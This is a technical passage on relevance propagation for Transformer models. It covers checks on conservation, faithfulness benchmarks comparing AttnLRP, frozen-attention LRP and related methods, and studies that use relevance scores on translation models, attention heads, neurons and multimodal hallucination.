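If the total is wrong, summing the relevance at each layer shows where the error begins. Multiplying the activations between two layers by their gradients and adding over all tokens gives the total at that depth. In a model with an encoder, the total at a decoder layer must include the relevance that higher layers have already sent to the encoder. These sums have to come before any rescaling, because dividing by the largest score, as LXT's examples do for plotting, discards the total.

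A correct total on one prompt can be a coincidence, so the last check is to plot the output against total relevance for many inputs. Ali and colleagues did this for the earlier digit classifier and for a Transformer that classified film reviews. With attention and LayerNorm frozen, the points lay close to the diagonal, and Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining small deviations to biases. The totals from gradient × input were much further from the output. On the film reviews, three methods based on attention weights also failed to conserve the output, though such methods are generally not designed to.

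The shape of the plot can help find the fault. A constant factor, such as a doubling at the last layer, puts the points on a straight line with the wrong slope, while a loss of relevance that varies between inputs scatters them.

Relevance on the first token is harder to diagnose, because the model may actually use that token. In the LLaMA 2 example above, relevance computed with frozen attention focused on the start-of-text marker. Arras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B with ALTI-Logit, which also freezes attention. But freezing cannot be the only cause, because LXT's scores for Qwen 3 also lean towards the first token, according to its page, which gives no reason. Explaining the difference between two logits can help, since it cancels whatever the first token adds equally to both.

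| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Huge values of both signs | The softmax rule puts relevance on scores near zero, and the ε-rule below divides by them | AttnLRP's softmax rule or frozen attention |
| Vanishing totals | The gradient still passes through the normaliser's denominator, or the explained quantity is a probability near 1 | Detach the denominator; explain a logit |
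| Totals that double at each product | Both factors receive the full relevance | Halve the product or freeze one factor |
| Noisy heatmap | The patch is missing, so the code computes plain gradient × input; in vision Transformers, the ε-rule in linear layers | Check the patch; use the γ-rule for images |
| Relevance piled on the first token | Frozen attention, poor support for the model, or real use of that token | Compare with AttnLRP; explain a difference of logits |
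| Signs that look reversed | A negative logit, especially in GPT-2 | Subtract another logit or the average logit |
| Total slightly off | Biases, position vectors or low precision | Set biases to zero; include positions; use 32-bit numbers |

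## Testing whether the scores reflect what the model uses

Relevance scores can add up to the logit and still misrepresent what the model uses, since shuffling them among the tokens leaves the total unchanged. A sum far from the logit is also weak evidence that the scores are wrong. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) introduces a method that uses AttnLRP's softmax rule. On 200 factual prompts, the sum of the method's scores differed from the logit by a normalised average of 0.73. On prompts of the same kind, the method still beat every other method tested at finding the tokens that the prediction depended on.

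Evidence of faithfulness must therefore come from outside the propagation. Most researchers either remove tokens and measure how the output changes, or compare the scores with evidence that people marked in advance. Some also randomise the model's weights, which should change the explanation.

### Removing tokens in order of relevance

A perturbation test ranks the tokens by relevance, removes them one at a time and records the logit after each step. If the ranking is right, the logit falls quickly when the most relevant tokens go first and slowly when the least relevant go first. Achtibat and colleagues average the logit over each curve. With $N$ tokens, and $x^k$ for the input after $k$ removals,

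$$A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} f(x^k), \qquad \Delta A = A_{\text{least relevant first}} - A_{\text{most relevant first}}.$$

Suppose a model outputs a logit of 8 for a four-token prompt. Removing the most relevant tokens first gives logits of 8, 3, 2 and 1, which average 3.5. Removing the least relevant first gives 8, 8, 7 and 5, which average 7. The area between the two curves is the difference between these averages, 3.5. A random ranking scores about zero.

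One curve alone can make a poor ranking look good. Achtibat and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and AtMan, which suppresses each token's attention scores in turn, on the vision Transformer ViT-B-16. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, where a lower logit is better, the average logit was 3.63 for SmoothGrad and 5.57 for AtMan. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, where a higher logit is better, the averages were 3.58 and 6.27. SmoothGrad's logit fell just as far in both orders, so its ranking was no better than random.

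Some tests start from a blank input and restore tokens instead of removing them. If the most relevant tokens are restored first, the test produces the same inputs as removing the least relevant tokens first, but in reverse order, so both versions give the same area.

### What counts as removal

A removed token has to be replaced with something, and researchers use different replacements. Ali et al. insert the marker for unknown words. Achtibat et al. and Jantsch et al. set the token's embedding to zero. For images, Lee and Millan Arias paste in a blurred copy of the same region.

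A zeroed token does not disappear. In a model without biases, its key and value in the first layer are zero, so its attention score is 0 and it still takes some attention away from other tokens. Masking the token gives it no attention at all. The two-token head worked through earlier, with an output of 2.762, shows how much this matters:

| Removed token | Output after zeroing its key and value | Output after masking it |
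|---|---|---|
| Source token 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Source token 2 | 2.642 | 3 |

Zeroing source token 2 lowers the output by 0.119, but masking it raises the output by 0.238, so even the sign of the token's effect depends on the removal method. Frozen attention gives this token a relevance of exactly 0.119 because it also measures contributions from zero. A test that replaces tokens with zeros may therefore favour rules that use zero as their reference point.

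The choice of how to remove pixels also makes scores from different papers hard to compare. AttnLRP's area between the curves on ViT-B-16 is 6.19 in Achtibat and colleagues' test, which sets pixels to zero, and 1.46 in Lee and Millan Arias's test, which blurs patches. The two tests also use different images and remove a different number of pixels per step, so only comparisons within one test are meaningful.

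The other weakness is that the altered inputs look unlike anything in the training data. Setting half of a prompt's embeddings to zero may worsen a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the missing words. Using the difference between two curves reduces this problem, because both are measured on damaged inputs, but doesn't eliminate it, because the two removal orders damage the input differently. For question answering, Jantsch and colleagues limit the damage by removing words from the passage but not the question.

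When Jantsch and colleagues removed all but the attention heads and neurons they had ranked highest, the probability of the correct answer rose above 140% of its original value on one task. It fell again as they restored components that lower that probability. Such components can be important, but restoring them lowers the score on a test that rewards a high probability.

### Comparing the scores with known evidence

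Ground-truth tests use undamaged inputs from tasks where people know which words should matter, and check whether those words get the most relevance. For example, SQuAD v2 contains questions about short passages, with the position of each answer marked. For questions that the model answered correctly, Achtibat and colleagues measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer, and how much the marked answer overlapped with the set of all tokens with positive relevance.

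Such a test assumes that the model relies on the evidence a person would choose, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this is not entirely accurate. In Lee and Millan Arias's results for the language model RoBERTa-large, the most relevant token lay inside the human-marked answer in 93.70% of cases, but inside the model's own answer in 97.47%. For Flan-T5-large, the figures were 95.06% and 98.64%. Some of the explanations' apparent errors therefore came from the model's answers.

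The overlap measure is also biased because it counts relevance on the question's words as a mistake. Those words help the model find the answer, so a method that explains queries and keys should give them some relevance. On the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's highest-scoring token fell inside the answer more often than AtMan's (0.96 against 0.86), but its overlap was lower (0.72 against 0.83).

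Arras and colleagues built a grammatical test from about 29,000 natural sentences. The model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the verb's subject counts as the correct evidence. For example, the subject in "these keys to the cabinet are" is "keys". But "these" also shows that the subject is plural, so if a model used "these", a faithful explanation of its choice would score lower.

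Mistakes in the labels can matter more than the choice of method. An earlier benchmark of this kind marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. Its creators reported a score of about 0.60 for their method ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, where the score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct token. With corrected labels, Arras and colleagues obtained 0.81. An automatic parser supplied the new labels, so some are probably still wrong.

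The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. One of the four measures Arras and colleagues tried requires positive relevance on every token of the subject and zero or negative relevance everywhere else. On this measure, gradient × input scored between 0.497 and 0.608, random relevance values about 0.50, and AttnLRP between 0.326 and 0.408. On the other three measures, AttnLRP did much better than gradient × input on every model. Arras and colleagues conclude that the sign of the relevance does not separate the subject from the other words in this way.

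### Attention's part in the early gains

Ali and colleagues published the first ablation of these rules for Transformers in 2022. They used the confidence test described earlier, which restores tokens to a blank text. They also removed tokens from lowest to highest absolute relevance and measured the squared change in the logits.

| Frozen parts | SST-2, confidence (higher is better) | SST-2, squared change (lower is better) | Average confidence over nine datasets |
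|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient × input) | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.737 |
| Normalisation | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.777 |
| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.783 |

Normalisation accounts for nearly all of the improvement on SST-2 when measured by confidence. Attention accounts for a larger share when measured by squared change, where freezing it lowers the error from 1.78 to 1.56, about two fifths of the total improvement. Confidence cannot rise above 1, so it may not show differences that are still visible in the logits.

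Freezing attention but not normalisation did worse than gradient × input on two of the nine datasets by confidence and on three by squared change. Freezing both gave the best result on all nine datasets by both measures.

These results show that the plain gradient's error inside attention heads did less harm than the collapse of relevance at normalisation, not that attention matters little to the models. A comparison between relevance propagation and gradient × input therefore mostly tests the normalisation rule. A test of the attention rules has to keep the normalisation rule the same.

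### AttnLRP against frozen attention

Achtibat and colleagues made that comparison, treating normalisation the same way in both methods. They tested LLaMA 2-7b on 4,000 texts per task and the vision Transformers on 3,200 images. For the film reviews in IMDB, they added a final linear layer to LLaMA 2 and trained only that layer.

| Model and task | Measure | Gradient × input | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
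|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | Area between curves | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia | Area between curves | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Top token in answer | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 | Top token in answer | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Area between curves | 0.80 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| ViT-L-16, ImageNet | Area between curves | 1.20 | 6.97 | 7.17 |
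| ViT-L-32, ImageNet | Area between curves | 0.98 | 5.99 | 6.06 |

AttnLRP leads in every row, but by very different margins. On LLaMA 2, the lead is far larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.13. On the vision Transformers, where both methods use the γ-rule, the lead is only 1% to 3%. For ViT-L-32, it is 0.07, and each score has a standard error of 0.04.

On Flan-T5-XL, a method outside the LRP family that combines attention weights with their gradients matched AttnLRP. Both gave their highest score to a token inside the answer in 94% of cases.

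The large gains on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral did not come from attention alone. Achtibat and colleagues began with every product frozen and then switched to AttnLRP's rules in one type of layer after another:

| Rules | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token | Flan-T5, top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything frozen | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
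| Also in gated feed-forward layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Also in the expert router | – | – | 0.96 | – |

On LLaMA 2, attention accounts for about half of the improvement (47% on reviews and 53% on Wikipedia). On Mixtral, it accounts for 20 of the 46 percentage points of improvement, and the router accounts for 18. These shares depend partly on the order of the changes, and Achtibat and colleagues tried only one order.

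Achtibat and colleagues also constructed part of the frozen baseline themselves, because Ali and colleagues had not discussed gated feed-forward layers or expert routers. They extended the principle by freezing the gates and routing weights too. Freezing attention but splitting relevance equally between the factors of the other products would give a stronger baseline.

The ablation also does not separate the effect of the halving rule from that of the softmax rule, because the attention step introduces both together. Neither benchmark includes methods that spread the constant term, such as Voita's. Achtibat and colleagues left out the rules of Voita and of Chefer because of the numerical problems mentioned earlier, and Arras and colleagues did so partly for the same reason.

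### A test where the order changes

Arras and colleagues' grammatical test gave less uniform results. They explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, using only sentences where the model chose the correct form. The table shows how often at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
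|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| LRP with frozen attention | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Size of gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

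AttnLRP is clearly best on both Llama models. On both GPT-2 models it comes third, behind ALTI-Logit in first place and frozen-attention LRP in second, both of which freeze the attention weights. The rank of the first correct token gives the same order. Measured by the fraction of positive relevance on the subject, frozen-attention LRP is slightly ahead of ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, and AttnLRP is still third. On BERT base, the gradient's magnitude alone does as well as AttnLRP.

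Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ, since most of the models' components are similar. Gated feed-forward layers, which Llama has and GPT-2 lacks, may add to AttnLRP's lead on Llama, but they cannot explain the whole pattern. They produced about half of AttnLRP's gain on LLaMA 2. But BERT also lacks them, and AttnLRP still beats frozen attention on BERT by more than 0.08.

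Even for one model, the better rule depends on the test. When You and colleagues tested BERT on short film reviews, frozen attention matched the effect of masking single words much better than AttnLRP did. In Arras and colleagues' grammatical test, AttnLRP did better on the same kind of model. The tasks differ, and You and colleagues judged success by the model's behaviour, while Arras and colleagues used grammatical labels. There is therefore no good reason to assume that a ranking from one model or task holds for another without a new test.

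### Comparisons on newer models

Jantsch and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for their main comparison. They zeroed the tokens with the highest scores and measured how much probability the correct next token kept. They then zeroed all the other tokens instead and measured it again. Their total score is the area under the curve from the second test minus the area under the curve from the first.

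| Method | Factual completion | SQuAD v2 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention weights, average over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

On SQuAD v2, averaging the attention weights came within 2.4 points of the best method. This test hardly separates a careful propagation rule from raw attention when the answer is in one place in the passage. The gap is much wider on the film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues found the same ordering on several other models, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-32B.

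This comparison does not include AttnLRP, but the results are still informative about its rules. By default, the new method splits the attribution in each head in the same proportions as AttnLRP, with half going through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys.

Jantsch and colleagues also varied the fractions, which tests halving against freezing more directly. They moved weight between two groups of paths. The first group contains the values and the ungated part of the feed-forward layers, and the second contains the queries, keys and gates. Sending everything through the first group amounts to freezing both attention and the gates. On the factual prompts, token scores were most faithful when the first group received 50% to 70%, while scores for individual heads and neurons were best at about 20%. Both results support giving the queries and keys a share. They also suggest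 that an equal split is a reasonable compromise, though the best split depends on the purpose.

To check that zeroed inputs had not produced the result, Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores for attention heads with activation patching, which replaces a head's activation and measures the actual change in the output. Over 1,024 heads and 200 prompts, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. The results support using the scores to find important heads, which is a different use from scoring tokens.

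Lee and Millan Arias compared AttnLRP with their own software on the image model ViT-B-16. Their software passed relevance only through the values, not through the softmax. Both scored 1.46 on 1,000 images, though the paper names two different image sets for this test. The two implementations also differ in their γ values and their rule for addition, but the equal scores are consistent with the small differences that Achtibat and colleagues found on vision Transformers.

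*Playing the Network Backward* made a broader comparison on a similar model, ViT-B/16. It tuned every adjustable method on 50 images, trying 2,021 configurations in all, and tested the chosen settings on 565 other images. The measures included the share of relevance inside the object's outline and the area under the falling logit curve for the first 20% of removals.

| Method | Relevance inside the object (higher is better) | Area after removal (lower is better) |
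|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1), frozen attention | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| The paper's method, tuned to locate objects | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.615 | 7.60 |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |

AttnLRP had the best removal score, by a small margin. The paper's own method, which also freezes attention, located objects best but did clearly worse on removal. Its settings concentrate relevance on a few patches, which can discard background that the network also used. A heatmap that matches a person's outline of the object is therefore not necessarily the most faithful.

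The same comparison shows that simple localisation measures can mislead. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by switching image regions on and off, placed its highest score inside the object in 96.1% of images, more than any other method. But it gives every pixel in a region the same score, and the measure counted a hit if any of the tied pixels lay inside the object. When the researchers instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, KernelSHAP no longer ranked first.

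### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained model should change if random numbers replace the trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a standard test in 2018. It randomises the layers one after another, starting at the output, and compares each new heatmap with the original. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned.

*Playing the Network Backward* applied the test to ViT-B/16. Randomising the whole network erased everything the model had learned, but heatmaps from the αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 and frozen attention still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. No other method in the comparison had a higher correlation.

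The paper traces this similarity to the final step of making the heatmap. It also reports the distance between the paths that relevance takes through the trained and the randomised network, on a scale from 0 for identical paths to 1 for no paths in common. That distance rose as soon as the last layer was randomised and stayed near the value for a fully random network. The propagation had changed, but adding up the paths at each pixel hid much of the change. One plausible reason is that the same image values enter the calculation whatever the weights are.

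Passing the test proves little by itself, because random scores would pass perfectly and heavy noise in a method's scores also makes passing easier. The test can detect an explanation that ignores the model, but a method that passes still needs a perturbation or ground-truth test.

### Positive-only rules and the later layers

For rules that allow only positive shares, there is a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Such a rule passes relevance through a layer by multiplying it by a matrix $P$ whose entries are never negative and whose columns each sum to 1. Over $L$ layers,

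$$R^{\text{input}} = P_1 P_2 \cdots P_L \, R^{\text{output}}.$$

As the number of layers grows, the columns of this product usually become more alike, so any two starting points with the same total lead to almost the same explanation. The lower layers then fix the pattern of the heatmap, and the later layers can change only its overall scale. Sixt and colleagues found this effect in image networks.

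In the earlier example, where each neuron passes 60% of its relevance straight down and 40% to its neighbour, every layer multiplies the difference between two starting points by 0.2. After 12 layers, about four billionths of the difference remains. Negative shares can prevent this shrinkage. If each neuron passes 300% of its relevance straight down and −200% to its neighbour, the total stays the same but the difference grows fivefold at each layer. The ε-rule allows such shares, so the argument does not apply to AttnLRP or to frozen attention with the ε-rule.

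The effect does occur in the method of Voita and colleagues. They use positive shares in linear layers, the softmax, normalisation and residual connections, so every step has the form that produces it. Doubling the relevance at products does not prevent the effect, because it changes only the size of the relevance, and the final rescaling to 1 removes that change.

Residual connections slow the loss because they carry part of the relevance straight down without mixing it. If a block sends three quarters of each neuron's relevance through the residual connection and mixes the remaining quarter as in the example, each block shrinks the difference to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 of its previous size. A Transformer layer usually has two blocks, one for attention and one for the feed-forward network. After 12 blocks, 7% of the difference remains, and after 24 blocks, 0.5%. These proportions are only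 illustrative, but they suggest the effect could be weak in a shallow translation model and severe in a deep language model.

The loss would also vary between layers of the same model. Explanations of two different logits start at the same position and differ only in how relevance is spread over the neurons there. Attention heads near the output receive relevance while that difference is still large, so the tokens they pass relevance to can depend on the logit. Heads farther from the output would pass on nearly the same relevance for either logit.

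The randomisation result on ViT-B/16 is the closest evidence here from a Transformer, but it is indirect. It shows that one member of the αβ family can be insensitive to learned weights. It does not test Voita's combination of rules, because the setting α = 2, β = 1 uses negative shares and the attention weights were frozen.

A direct test that needs little computation is to apply Voita's rules to the logit of the predicted word and then to the logit of an unlikely word in the same sentence. If the two sets of token scores were nearly identical over many sentences, the scores would reflect how the network routes information in general, not why it predicted one word over the other. Repeating the comparison after randomising only the last few layers would show how much those layers contribute to the scores.

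## What studies have concluded from relevance scores

Voita and colleagues designed their rules to measure how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and how much on the prefix, the part of the translation it has already produced. A model that relies too heavily on the prefix may hallucinate, producing fluent text that has little to do with the source.

### Source and prefix in translation

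The researchers trained English-to-French Transformers of the base size, with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and eight heads per attention layer. They used random subsets of WMT14, a public collection of translated sentences, ranging from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. At each step they explained the logit of the model's top-ranked token, then separately added up the relevance of the source tokens and the prefix tokens. Each result is an average over 1,000 sentence pairs that all had the same lengths, such as 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. Other lengths gave the same patterns.

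The source's share of the relevance starts at 1, because there is no prefix yet, and falls as the translation grows. Voita and colleagues suggest that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use but makes it harder to stay fluent. Some of the fall may occur simply because the prefix contains more tokens. If every token counted equally, a 20-token source would hold 20/21 of the relevance (95%) at the second step and 20/42 (48%) at the 23rd. Voita and colleagues do not compare their results with such a baseline. The share also drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token, which prefix length can't explain because the prefix is only one token longer than at the previous step.

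Voita and colleagues also measured the entropy of the relevance scores, which is higher when relevance is spread across more tokens. Entropy over the source tokens rose for the first two thirds of the translation and then fell, but it was very high for the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token. They conclude that the decision to end a sentence requires broad context. Entropy over the prefix rose with its length, which they take as a sign that the model actually uses long contexts. That evidence is weaker, since the maximum possible entropy also rises with the number of tokens.

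The comparisons between prefixes and between models are more informative:

| Change | Source share | Spread of relevance over source tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own prefix instead of the reference translation | Higher | Narrower |
| Random prefix instead of the reference translation | Much lower | Wide |
| Minimum risk training | Higher | Narrower |
| Word dropout on the target side | Higher | Wider |
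| Word dropout on the source side | About the same | Wider |
| More training data | Generally higher | Narrower |

The random prefixes were real French sentences paired with the wrong source, so they were fluent but unrelated to it. A single random token caused a large drop in the source share, which stayed low at every later position. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model entering a hallucination mode.

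The three training rows concern exposure bias and were measured with each model's own prefixes. In standard training the model always sees a correct prefix, but in use it sees its own output, which may contain mistakes. Minimum risk training reduces this mismatch by sampling whole translations from the model (50 per sentence here, plus the reference) and lowering their expected error. Word dropout replaces 10% of the tokens with random ones during training.

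With random prefixes, the model with minimum risk training had the highest source share. Target-side dropout raised the share, while source-side dropout lowered it. The dropout results are a useful check on the measure, because noise on one side should make a model rely less on that side. These experiments did not count hallucinations. To connect the results to hallucination, Voita and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and Sennrich, who found that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations.

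The source share also changed direction during training. In the model trained on 1 million pairs, it first fell as relevance became concentrated on fewer tokens, then rose as relevance spread out again. In a third, much slower stage, the share changed direction again, but little else changed. The model's distribution of relevance was already close to final after about 20,000 of 57,000 training batches. With 20 million pairs, there was a fourth stage in which relevance slowly became more concentrated again.

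### How far these results depend on the rule

The source and prefix shares always sum to 100%, so a change in them doesn't reveal which contribution changed. For example, if the source contributes 3 and the prefix 1, the source share is 75%. If the prefix's contribution rises to 3 and the source's stays at 3, the source share falls to 50%.

Counting only positive contributions can also change the balance between source and prefix. Suppose the source contributes 5 and −4, and the prefix contributes 2. The source's share is 1 of 3, or 33%, when negative contributions are included, and 5 of 7, or 71%, when they are left out. Voita and colleagues chose the positive-only setting after looking at heatmaps, which risks favouring scores that match what the researcher expects.

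The rule for attention also affects the level of the source share. Relevance that a cross-attention query receives counts towards the prefix unless a lower layer passes it to the encoder. Suppose 30% of the decoder's relevance enters cross-attention at each of six layers. With frozen attention, all of that goes to the encoder, and the source ends up with $1 - 0.7^6$, or 88%. If the query receives a quarter of it, as happens when both products split relevance equally between their inputs and the softmax conserves it, the source ends up with $1 - 0.775^6$, or 78%. A claim such as "the source accounts for 80% of this prediction" therefore depends on the rule as well as the model.

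Comparisons made with the same rule are safer, because a constant bias affects both sides, but they can still be wrong. For example, a new training method could change the size of the negative contributions, and the positive-only rule would not show that change.

### Measuring the source share another way

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, measured source and prefix contributions without relevance propagation. Their method, ALTI+, freezes the attention weights and writes the output $y_i$ of each attention block as a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each input token, plus a bias. A token's contribution depends on how close its vector is to the output:

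$$c_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. If the output is (3, 1) and two tokens supply (3, 0) and (0, 1), their contributions are 75% and 25%. ALTI+ then multiplies the contributions across layers, leaving out the feed-forward networks.

Ferrando and colleagues studied a German-to-English model and M2M, a multilingual model for 100 languages. They found that the source sentence contributed little when the models hallucinated or translated into a low-resource language, one with little training data. Both results agree with the earlier study, where random prefixes lowered the source share and more training data raised it. Ferrando and colleagues did not retest minimum risk training or the training stages.

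*Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (2024) uses ALTI+ to study how speech translation models learn to use their source. Earlier work using relevance propagation had found that the source's share of relevance in text models falls early in training. The paper describes this as a period when the model is mainly learning to produce the target language.

The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent. ALTI+ also produces non-negative shares that sum to 1, and it counts a vector that points away from the output as zero. A more direct test would keep the prefix fixed, replace the source sentence and measure how much the prediction changes.

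The two studies interpret the source's end-of-sentence token differently. Voita and colleagues found that it influenced the translation much more than any other source token, and suggested that the model might use it to estimate the distance to the end of the sentence. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that attending to this token, or to the final punctuation mark, lets information from the prefix pass through. Such tokens carry little information, so the residual connection dominates when the model attends to them.

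Both findings could be correct, because Voita and colleagues divided each source token's relevance by the total source relevance at that step. Suppose the source receives 10% of the relevance at one step and 90% at another. If the end-of-sentence token receives 80% of the source relevance at the first step and a content word receives 80% at the second, both score 0.8, although their shares of the total relevance are 8% and 72%. The end-of-sentence token could therefore score highly because it receives most of the source relevance at steps where the source contributes little to the prediction.

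### Ranking attention heads

Relevance can also be computed for parts of the model instead of tokens. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, stopped the backward pass at the output of each encoder head and added up the relevance there. They used the ε-rule, normalised the scores within each layer and averaged them over a development set. This requires no rule for the softmax of the head being scored, but relevance still has to pass through the attention layers above it.

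In translation models from English to Russian, German and French, a few heads in each layer held much more relevance than the rest. Many of these heads had a recognisable function. Positional heads attended to the next or previous token, and syntactic heads connected words such as a verb and its object. One head in the first layer attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest word in 66% of sentences containing an uncommon word.

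In general, relevant heads were also "confident", meaning they usually put most of their attention on one token. The rare-word head, however, had the highest relevance in its layer despite low confidence, so ranking heads by attention weights alone would have missed it.

The researchers tested how important the heads were by pruning them. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates, so that training determined which heads to switch off. The specialised heads were pruned last. On the English–Russian WMT data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a score for similarity to reference translations, by only 0.15. On subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25.

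Pruning strongly supports the claim that a few encoder heads are enough, which doesn't depend on any relevance rule. It gives weaker support for the exact ranking of heads by relevance. The gates chose heads without using the relevance scores, and some functions moved to other heads as training continued, so the pruning results and the scores match on types of head rather than individual heads. Because the scores are normalised within each layer, they also can't be used to compare the importance of heads in different layers.

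### Finding neurons that carry a fact

AttnLRP traced relevance to single neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model completed with "Arctic", one neuron in layer 17 stood out. Wikipedia summaries that strongly activated this neuron mentioned low temperatures, and its output weights favoured words such as "freezing" and "Arctic".

They then switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another in layer 18, which they had linked to sweets. The model now placed ice bears in the "sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness produced "desert" instead.

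These interventions show that the neurons can steer the output, but they are weak evidence for the relevance ranking. The first intervention changed two neurons at once, and strongly amplifying a neuron that promotes sweets might produce words about sweets whatever its relevance score. The study reports examples rather than a success rate. A stricter test would switch off only the top-ranked neurons over many prompts and compare the effect with that of switching off equally active neurons with low relevance.

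### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested relevance against interventions more systematically. They wanted to predict the result of activation patching with values from a second prompt, which requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates that result for all components at once from the gradient. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from relevance propagation:

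$$\hat{c} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \rho, \qquad \text{where } R_i = a_i \, \rho_i.$$

An ordinary relevance score measures a component's contribution relative to zero, while RelP measures it relative to the component's activation on the second prompt. RelP therefore gives a more specific estimate of how the output would change if that component had processed the second prompt instead.

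The main test used sentences such as "When Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". Each was paired with a prompt that swapped the roles of the two names. On 100 such pairs, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and RelP with the effects measured by activation patching in eight models. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved most on attribution patching for these outputs and for the residual stream, the running sum that the residual connections carry through the model.

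In a second test, on subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients. That method averages gradients along a path between two inputs and needs more computation.

This is the most direct check by intervention among these studies, because it compares the relevance scores with the measured effect of changing each component. However, the main test covers one task with template sentences, and a few components with large effects can dominate a correlation. RelP also freezes the attention weights, so it misses any effect that works through later attention scores. The near-perfect correlation suggests that such effects mattered little for the feed-forward layers on this task, but they may matter more elsewhere.

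RelP also requires a suitable second prompt. The method of Jantsch and colleagues does not need one, but its scores describe contributions to a single prediction rather than the effect of a particular change.

### Using relevance to reduce hallucination

Models that process images or sound together with text sometimes describe things that are not in the image or sound. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses AttnLRP to measure how much of each prediction's relevance falls on image or audio tokens. Its method, LIME, tries to raise that share by making small changes to the keys and values at every step as the model generates its answer. A penalty keeps the predicted probabilities close to the original ones, and the model's weights do not change.

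With the image model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens' share of relevance rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Average accuracy on questions about whether an object is in a picture rose from 79.83% to 87.89%. In image descriptions, the share of sentences mentioning an object not in the image fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the descriptions also mentioned slightly fewer of the real objects.

The rise in relevance is not evidence in itself, because LIME optimises it directly. The paper's control experiment is more useful. It kept the procedure the same but varied which tokens should gain or lose relevance:

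| Target of the change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 83.24% |
| Raise random tokens | 83.35% |
| Raise all image tokens (LIME) | 90.44% |
| Lower all image tokens | 82.65% |
| Raise only the tokens that show the object | 92.12% |
| Lower only the tokens that show the object | 79.82% |

Raising random tokens had almost no effect, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing the model. The choice of tokens mattered.

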